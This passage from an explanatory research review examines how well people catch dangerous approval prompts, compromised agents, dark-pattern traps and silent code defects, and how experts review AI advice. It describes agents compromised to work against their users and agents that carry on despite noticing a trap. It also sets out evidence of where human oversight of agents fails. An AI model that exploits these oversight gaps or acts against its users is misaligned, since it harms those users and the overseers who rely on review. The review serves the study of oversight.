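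Finally, Anthropic set up the comparison and had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. Its article does not list the commands or give the number of different ones. If they resembled the commands that the automated reviewer was built to block, this would have raised the reviewer's 89% and widened the gap, but it would not by itself have lowered the testers' score. Anthropic did publish some facts that count against its product, including the 11% of commands that the automated reviewer allowed. It also still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense for someone who sits down to examine one important change, but the experiment gives no reason to think that people pay the same attention to a prompt in the middle of other work.

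Together, these limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of what any particular user would catch. The result is still evidence against the claim that human authorisation is highly reliable, because even users who caught three times as many clearly dangerous commands as the testers would approve about 59% of them.

### Replies and other tests

Willison, a programmer who writes about agent security, replied the day after Anthropic published. He accepted that people approve too much and that constant requests for approval don't make them act safely, but he had doubts about the replacement. He pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He concluded that he should run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

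No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment since. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that it was still "insufficiently understood" how developers judge individual permission requests. The companies best placed to repeat the experiment aren't neutral, since OpenAI has also moved towards automated review. In April, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presented an optional mode for OpenAI's coding agent that stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval does.

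Two other tests from August 2026 used different methods, and people did far better in both:

| | Anthropic | Yan | Wauters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people from outside the software industry | Players in over 40,000 rounds of a browser game |
| What they judged | Technical commands | Actions described in plain language | Technical commands |
| How many requests deserved refusal | One per session | 7 of 18 | About 34% |
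| What else they had to do | Coding tasks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | About two thirds |

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of a game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed one threat in three. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved every command.

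But the players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands, almost the same as the automated reviewer's 89% in Anthropic's experiment. The commands were different, and many players probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the game had attracted attention. Even so, the gap between the players' 88.3% and the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers is too large for who took part to explain entirely. Many people apparently can recognise a destructive command when that is all they have to do and every third command is a threat. Anthropic's testers also had code to write, and had no reason to expect the next prompt to be different. This suggests that they missed commands more because they weren't paying attention than because they couldn't recognise the danger, although nobody has tested the same people under both conditions.

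The other test is closer to what a shop owner would face. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of messages, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven were what Yan calls overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

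The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They also allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so their false-alarm rate was 5.9%, a figure that Anthropic's experiment lacks. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8. Much of the overreach they allowed was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and which many people would welcome. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68%. Roughly a third of them let the agent read their bank transactions, and a similar share let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

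Yan's participants had favourable conditions. The prompts described each action in plain words, including any amount or recipient. Participants answered only 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, while Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. But the money and messages weren't real, so the participants had as little to lose as Anthropic's testers.

Another group of 44 participants had help from a model, which allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Having fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful.

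Letting people overrule an automated reviewer could cancel most of its benefit. When Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. In the experiment, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, but testers approved 800 of those 937. If the testers had made the final decision on the blocked commands and answered the same way, the process would have stopped only 137 commands, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. A notice that the automated reviewer had blocked the command would probably make people more careful, but the experiment didn't include one.

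## Do people notice when an agent has been manipulated or has made a hidden mistake?

A user can refuse a dangerous command that appears on the screen. Often, though, the user sees only the finished work, which can look fine even when an attacker has tampered with what the agent read. The work can also contain a silent defect, an error that the available checks do not reveal.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a mistake by an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps on request. The agent reversed the logic of a login check, so it blocked authorized users and let everyone else in. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the apps caught the error. More than 170 apps went live with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

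Cases like this show that people can miss such problems, but not how often they do. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the frequency. One used compromised agents, one used manipulative websites and one used faulty code.

### Working with a compromised agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 paid participants through the website Prolific. About half used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or another technical field. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email, writing a medical report or comparing ways to travel. Without telling participants beforehand, the researchers had compromised the agent in every task so that it worked against its user, for example by recommending the wrong candidate.

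The questionnaire asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" as having perceived the attack, and those who also correctly described how it worked as having identified it. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% perceived the attack and 2.7% identified it.

Perception is a generous measure because it includes people who were unsure about something odd but unrelated. Identification is stricter and excludes, for example, a manager who avoids the harm by seeing that the recommended candidate is weak and picking someone else, without knowing what went wrong with the agent. Neither measures how many people rejected the agent's work, which is what would have protected them.

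The 8.6% and 2.7% in the paper's summary apply only to the group with the weakest warning, though the summary presents them as covering everyone. Two other groups got stronger warnings and did better, which raised the average perception rate for all 303 people to 14.1%. (This average fits the group sizes in the paper's tables, which are 183, 60 and 60, but not the three groups of about 100 described in its text.) The paper also lists 85 people, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The lower rates are most likely shares of tasks, and each person had three chances to notice something. If so, somewhat more people noticed an attack than the summary suggests, but 72% missed all three.

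Some attacks left very little visible on the screen, so even a careful user could have missed them. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models are much harder to compromise. This difference matters less here because the experiment measures what people notice once an attack has succeeded.

### Experts and warnings

Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants said they often checked the output of AI systems. In practice, this could mean checking only part of it, as one participant later explained: "I only checked the first few things if they matched".

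IT and coding professionals did slightly worse than everyone else at noticing attacks. With the weakest warning, they perceived 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for general users. In two tasks about code, where they should have had an advantage, they perceived 0% and 9.1%, while general users perceived 8.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and think professionals judged the quality of the agent's output but assumed the agent itself was working properly. That is plausible, but the paper reports no significance test for these differences, and gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise didn't help.

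The groups differed in the warnings they received. One group got a notice at the start, but only 24% of them said they had noticed it. Another got a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies and perceived 20% of attacks. The last group got an alert that stopped the task when the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. They perceived 25% of attacks and identified 17.2%.

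Even with the alert, which appeared at the suspicious output, people noticed only 25% of the attacks. The rate would probably be lower in real products, which could show such an alert only if their software had already flagged the output.

Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. An alert could have raised the perception rate simply by making people suspicious of everything. However, the rise in correct identifications suggests that at least some of the improvement was real, since general suspicion would not help people describe an attack.

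Participants who missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards if they had seen one of the two stronger warnings. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. Having a warning system is usually a good reason to feel safer, but these warnings appeared during an actual attack.

The alert helped more when people could easily check the output. Perception rose from 6.3% with the initial notice to 40% with the alert for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. A reader can tell fairly quickly whether a letter reads oddly. The alert helped much less when people had to go through prices or messages in detail, with perception rising from 7.9% to 15% for travel options and from 9.3% to 15% for email. These figures are rough because the 60 people were divided among three sets of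 tasks, so only about 20 would have seen the alert in each task, and 15% of 20 is three people.

Participants rated the attack on the medical report the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that people know which tasks are risky and still don't act more safely. Their evidence for this is weak. Participants learned about the manipulation from the question about severity, so their ratings don't show what they knew while they were working.

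### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Ordinary websites can mislead an agent too. Many use dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a countdown that hurries the buyer and a pre-ticked box that lets the site share personal data.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 16 test websites, each built with one dark pattern. The researchers first tested six agents on them, all from 2024 or early 2025. Four were general models connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator. The agents often avoided a trap without any sign of recognising it, and sometimes recognised one and carried on regardless. Claude 3.7, for example, noted a duplicate item in the shopping cart, then went to the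 checkout anyway.

The researchers then tested supervision with 22 people. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, the strongest of the six agents, on the other eight. The experiment therefore compares supervising an agent with working alone, not with leaving the agent unsupervised. The supervisors watched a recording of Operator at work. They could pause it, approve Operator's actions by letting it run, or refuse by skipping the task.

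According to the paper's figures, people were less likely to fall for the dark pattern when supervising in 10 of the 16 tasks, although the text gives the number as 14. In four of the other tasks, everyone avoided it in both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse when supervising. Each figure is based on about 10 to 12 people, so one person could account for some of the smaller differences.

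It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the supervisors. In the earlier test, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 traps on its own, and in the other five tasks it had stopped to ask the user. If we group the tasks this way and average the published rates, we can see where people struggled:

| Share of traps avoided | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks where Operator avoided the trap itself | 90% | 98% |
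| Five tasks where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 tasks | 72% | 85% |

If the recordings resembled the earlier test, supervisors in the 11 tasks could avoid the trap just by letting the agent carry on. The five tasks where the agent handed the decision back are a better test of human judgement. In those tasks, supervisors did clearly better than people working alone, but still fell for nearly half of the traps.

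Participants' readiness to stop seems to have helped them. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, even if they had not spotted the dark pattern. Tang and colleagues counted this as a success. But participants lost nothing by skipping a task, whereas someone who wanted the subscription would have more reason to let the agent continue. The study also did not measure how often people stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

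Although supervisors avoided more dark patterns, they noticed slightly fewer. Participants reported seeing no deceptive design in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. They tended to look only at what the agent had chosen. One said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones". Supervising also took mental effort. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing some of the actions. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

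In two later tests, people fell for dark patterns about as often as the participants who worked alone in this experiment, but the results for agents varied widely. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided 67.5% of dark patterns, and the best of five agents, which used GPT-5, avoided 68.3%. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people fell for 31% to 33% of dark patterns, while agents fell for more than 70%. Larger models and those that reasoned more were easier to manipulate. A supervisor may therefore be much better than the agent at resisting manipulation or no better, depending on the website. All these agents are at least a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current agents would do.

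### Silent defects in an agent's code

In both of those experiments, somebody was trying to mislead the user, whereas the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* faced ordinary mistakes. Each used a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

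One task was to add up each customer's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. For a customer with a £50 charge and a £50 refund, the total should have been zero, but the program would have shown £50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. To find it, the programmer had to test a refund or read that part of the code.

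Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones in 65 of the 71 cases, so a lack of checking does not explain why they missed the defects. The table shows how far they got in each half of the experiment. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

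| Number of cases in which participants | First three tasks (36 defects) | Last three tasks (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Did an extra check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Participants most often missed the defect because their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't understand what it meant. In the second half, participants checked the right things more often and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often overall. The feedback may have caused this improvement, but practice with the tasks could also have helped.

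More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects (16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Perhaps people who use agents a lot get better at delegating but get little practice at finding this kind of error, since they aren't told when they miss one.

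Participants seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but one of 11 (9.1%) when a task the agent did correctly came in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to restore people's trust, which would be a problem for anyone supervising a mostly reliable agent.

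However, the 11 cases come from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The 9.1% rate is also probably so low partly by chance. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that half of the experiment resolved about 39% of silent defects, and the rate should have fallen back to roughly that level if the extra attention had simply worn off.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

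After each task, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated how sure they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing the results of their earlier work hardly lowered their confidence in the second half, even though most had just learned that they had missed a defect.

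Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same with 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. With a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, their d′ was about 0.6, which is only a little better than guessing.

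The programmers spent an average of 97 seconds on faulty assertions they wrongly accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught. Some assertions came with an explanation in plain English, but the explanations gave no overall benefit. Programmers who read an incomplete explanation were less accurate than those who read an exact one, yet more confident than those who read none.

Experience predicted accuracy in *Looks Fine to Me* but not in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, possibly because the tasks differed. Kaufman and Murali asked people to judge a single line of logic, while participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run the code and design their own tests, which gave skilled programmers more ways to use what they knew.

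People are overconfident outside coding too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

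In a second small study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a new display, which helped another 12 people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display than with the old one.

Li and colleagues asked people about their confidence before the tasks rather than after, and the answers were no more useful. People who felt sure they could spot problems with AI perceived 8.0% of attacks, while those who were less sure perceived 8.9%.

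This is probably because people base their confidence on the checks they have done. A programmer whose three tests all pass has good reason to feel confident, and will feel just as confident whether or not a fourth test would have failed. To doubt the result, the programmer would have to think of the missing test, and anyone who thinks of it will usually run it.

Asking people how thoroughly they checked works a little better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for the silent defects that participants caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Of the sixteen people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

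But repairing a defect takes time, and finding one probably makes people feel thorough, so neither measure would necessarily give a warning beforehand. The ratings were also useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because some people always rate themselves highly. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed when someone was missing a defect.

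### Why supervision worked better on the websites

| | Li and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | *Looks Fine to Me* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 303 | 22 | 36 |
| What was wrong | An attacker had compromised the agent | A website used a dark pattern | The agent's code had a silent defect |
| What counted as success | Reporting something odd | Not falling for the trap | Fixing the defect |
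| Success rate | 8.6% to 25%, depending on the warning | 72% alone, 85% when supervising | 39% |

In all three experiments, people did best when a problem was visible and easy to check. On the websites, 70% of those working alone noticed an extra item in their shopping cart, because they knew they had ordered only one, but only 20% avoided a data-sharing clause deep in the terms and conditions. After an alert prompted them to look, participants with a compromised agent were much more likely to perceive an attack in a letter than in a list of travel prices. The programmers almost always did an extra check, but often one that took little effort and could not have revealed the defect.

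The success rates are not comparable because the two studies defined success differently. Tang and colleagues counted every trap that supervisors avoided, whether or not they noticed it. Supervisors avoided 85% of the traps on the websites but reported seeing a deceptive design in at most 34% of tasks, even though the questionnaire explained what deceptive design was. Counting only the traps that people noticed would have made supervision look slightly harmful. Li and colleagues did not count everyone who ended up with an acceptable result, a measure that might have included people who succeeded by luck.

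The different measures don't explain the whole gap. On the websites, the agent was not working against its user. Operator avoided most of the traps and stopped to ask about the rest, so the person and the agent could make up for some of each other's mistakes. The supervisors could also compare the agent's plan with the web page. The compromised agent was itself the source of the misleading information, and participants relied on its output to do the task.

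Supervisors on the websites also had an easier job. They only had to watch the agent take each step, and an unexpected step gave them a reason to stop even if they didn't know what was wrong. The people working with a compromised agent had a task to finish, and its output usually looked like ordinary completed work. One said they missed the warnings because they were "more focused on solving problems". The testers in Anthropic's approval-prompt experiment also had other work to do, and they missed most of the dangerous commands.

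Supervision therefore seems most useful when the agent is reasonably reliable and its mistakes are visible in its actions. To catch a compromised agent, people would need evidence that did not come from the agent, such as the candidates' original CVs or the prices on the travel company's own site. The participants choosing a job candidate had the CVs, but people use an agent for a task like that to avoid reading them all.

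## Does expert review work in medicine, hiring and lending?

The participants in the experiments so far were mostly programmers, paid testers and members of the public. Professionals in medicine, hiring and lending might do better, since they judge cases in a field they know well. Most of the evidence on this concerns AI systems that suggest a diagnosis or grade a job applicant and leave the decision to a professional, rather than agents that act on their own.

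Expert reviewers in medicine, hiring and lending have an easier job than people supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers of older AI systems had a single output to check, such as a risk score, whereas an agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. Both jobs still require the expert to recognise a wrong answer. A doctor who can't spot a wrong diagnosis when it is the only one on the screen is unlikely to spot it when it is one step in an agent's long record of work.

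### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

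The physicians with faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. They also scored lower on a broader measure of reasoning, 73.3% compared with 84.9%. These averages understate the effect of faulty advice, because half of the first group's cases came with correct advice. If the physicians matched the other group on those cases, they got only about 62% right on the three with faulty advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the right answers probably came from physicians who never saw the faulty advice.

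The comparison group had error-free AI advice, so the trial can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. An earlier experiment with 223 health professionals suggests that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong AI advice lowered the professionals' accuracy to well below the baseline.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell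 from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Doctors resist wrong advice when it looks poorly supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

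The researchers didn't assign the convincing sources at random, so the questions where a wrong answer seemed well supported may have been harder. Relying on sources was still reasonable, because the AI was right far more often when its sources supported its answer, and checking them helped physicians correct many of their own mistakes. But relying on sources misled physicians when a source appeared to support a wrong answer.

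### Professionals who know that the AI is biased

Hiring and lending differ from medicine because a recommendation can be accurate and still be unfair. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment to test whether human oversight corrects such unfairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which was publicised in January 2025. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy, and each chose between two applicants 12 times.

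The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for the researchers. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of a sum of money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well. Some 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had help from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

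The professionals followed the two AIs equally. Without an AI, they had tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias. The professionals were supposed to correct an unfair system, but they picked up some of its bias despite a warning.

However, the professionals often went against the AI. They chose the applicant it clearly favored only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an automated system's advice, and find no sign of automation bias. Because the professionals often went against the generic AI, they probably discriminated less than it would have alone, but they also lost most of the benefit of its better predictions.

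Part of the explanation may be how the professionals understood their job. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Nobody had told them when to override a recommendation, and they wanted to know. The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one (about 91% compared with 85%), so a professional who cared only about picking the best performer had little reason to reject it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations should monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

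HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices followed the AI's bias more closely. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base their choices on. Professionals with strong views of their own might be harder to sway, but the German and Italian professionals showed that those views can be biased too.

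### Do experts lose their skill?

Reviewers also have to stay good at doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to point out possible growths. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors got used to it.

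Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

The change in workload might explain some of the drop in detection. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also changed, although the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. The AI may have made them less attentive whether or not they were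 using it, or something else about those months may have lowered detection.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away:

| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
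|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones are for polyps of at least 5 mm, so only the changes along each row are comparable. After adjustment, neither Norwegian group's figures differed significantly between the first and last phases.

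Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The drop in Poland may therefore have been a temporary lapse that ends once the AI is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since it did not improve their results even while it was on. The trial was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies make a short-term drop plausible but give little evidence that a few months with AI permanently destroys an expert's skill. Neither tested whether the doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

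### A division of labour that worked

Breast cancer screening in Sweden is a much more encouraging case. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial that began in 2021, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

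The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Using the AI cut their reading workload by 44% without increasing false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. If each reading counts equally, a 44% cut means that nearly nine in ten women had one human reader instead of two.

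Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading. The rest were interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026).

These figures imply that radiologists with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening without harm, or might have grown too slowly to do any. The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore probably overstates how many more dangerous cancers radiologists caught with AI. Even so, radiologists with AI did at least as well as those without it, with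 a little over half the work.

Unlike someone answering approval prompts, who judges a finished conclusion, each radiologist read the mammogram itself and so had evidence that did not come from the AI. The AI's score was used to decide where a second reader would be most useful. A wrong AI suggestion could still mislead a radiologist, as in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but the trial's results already include any such harm. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the remaining human readings added.

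### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Review is harder to justify if the reviewer is less accurate than the system. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that MAI-DxO, its diagnostic system, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*).

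The 21 generalist physicians in the comparison solved about 20% of the 304 cases, but they worked without textbooks, search engines or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) reasonably objected that doctors depend on these resources, and that 21 physicians were too few for broad conclusions. The restrictions probably made the gap look larger than it would be in practice. A study in Science in April 2026 is harder to dismiss because it included real emergency patients' cases. In it, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

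These studies compare doctors with AI, but oversight depends on how well doctors perform when reviewing the AI's answers. Several trials have tested doctors using AI. In a 2024 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the researchers could not show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

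Simple arithmetic shows why. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × f

Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 10% of its right answers. For 1,000 cases, the result depends on how good the AI already is:

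| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 180 | 70 | 81% |
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 89.7% |

The same reviewer who improves a mediocre AI's results makes a very good AI's results worse, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Here, review stops helping once the AI is about 86% accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer would have to be 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to break even.

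In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more accurate with an AI's help than alone, but they would have done better still by copying every answer it gave. Their counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians were right in 70.8% of cases alone and 82.6% with the AI. In 31 cases they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. But they also kept a wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI was right, and in another six they abandoned a right answer that the AI had also given, so they got 36 fewer cases right than the AI did.

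This result doesn't show that dermatologists should copy the AI's answers in a clinic, because the questions came from public tests that the AI might have seen in training. When Chanda and colleagues gave the same underlying model open-ended questions based on more recent cases, it answered only 62.2% correctly, even with retrieved sources. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but physicians who corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as before would have improved the results of an AI with 62.2% accuracy. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate the AI is on its own patients before it can tell whether overrides help.

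A less accurate reviewer can still raise accuracy by choosing the right cases to override. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, a physician working alone diagnoses 50% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, only the AI would be right in about 40 and only the physician in about ten. A physician who always insisted on their own diagnosis would lower accuracy from 80% to 50%, but one who overrode the AI in just those ten cases would raise it to 90%. Because the AI would be right in most disagreements, the physician needs some reason beyond the disagreement itself to think a particular answer is wrong, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned to the AI.

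### Reasons to keep a less accurate reviewer

Review serves purposes besides accuracy. Even with a correct diagnosis, one patient may want an operation that another would refuse, so someone has to explain the options and obtain consent. An AI could do much of the explaining, but being accurate doesn't give it the right to decide for the patient.

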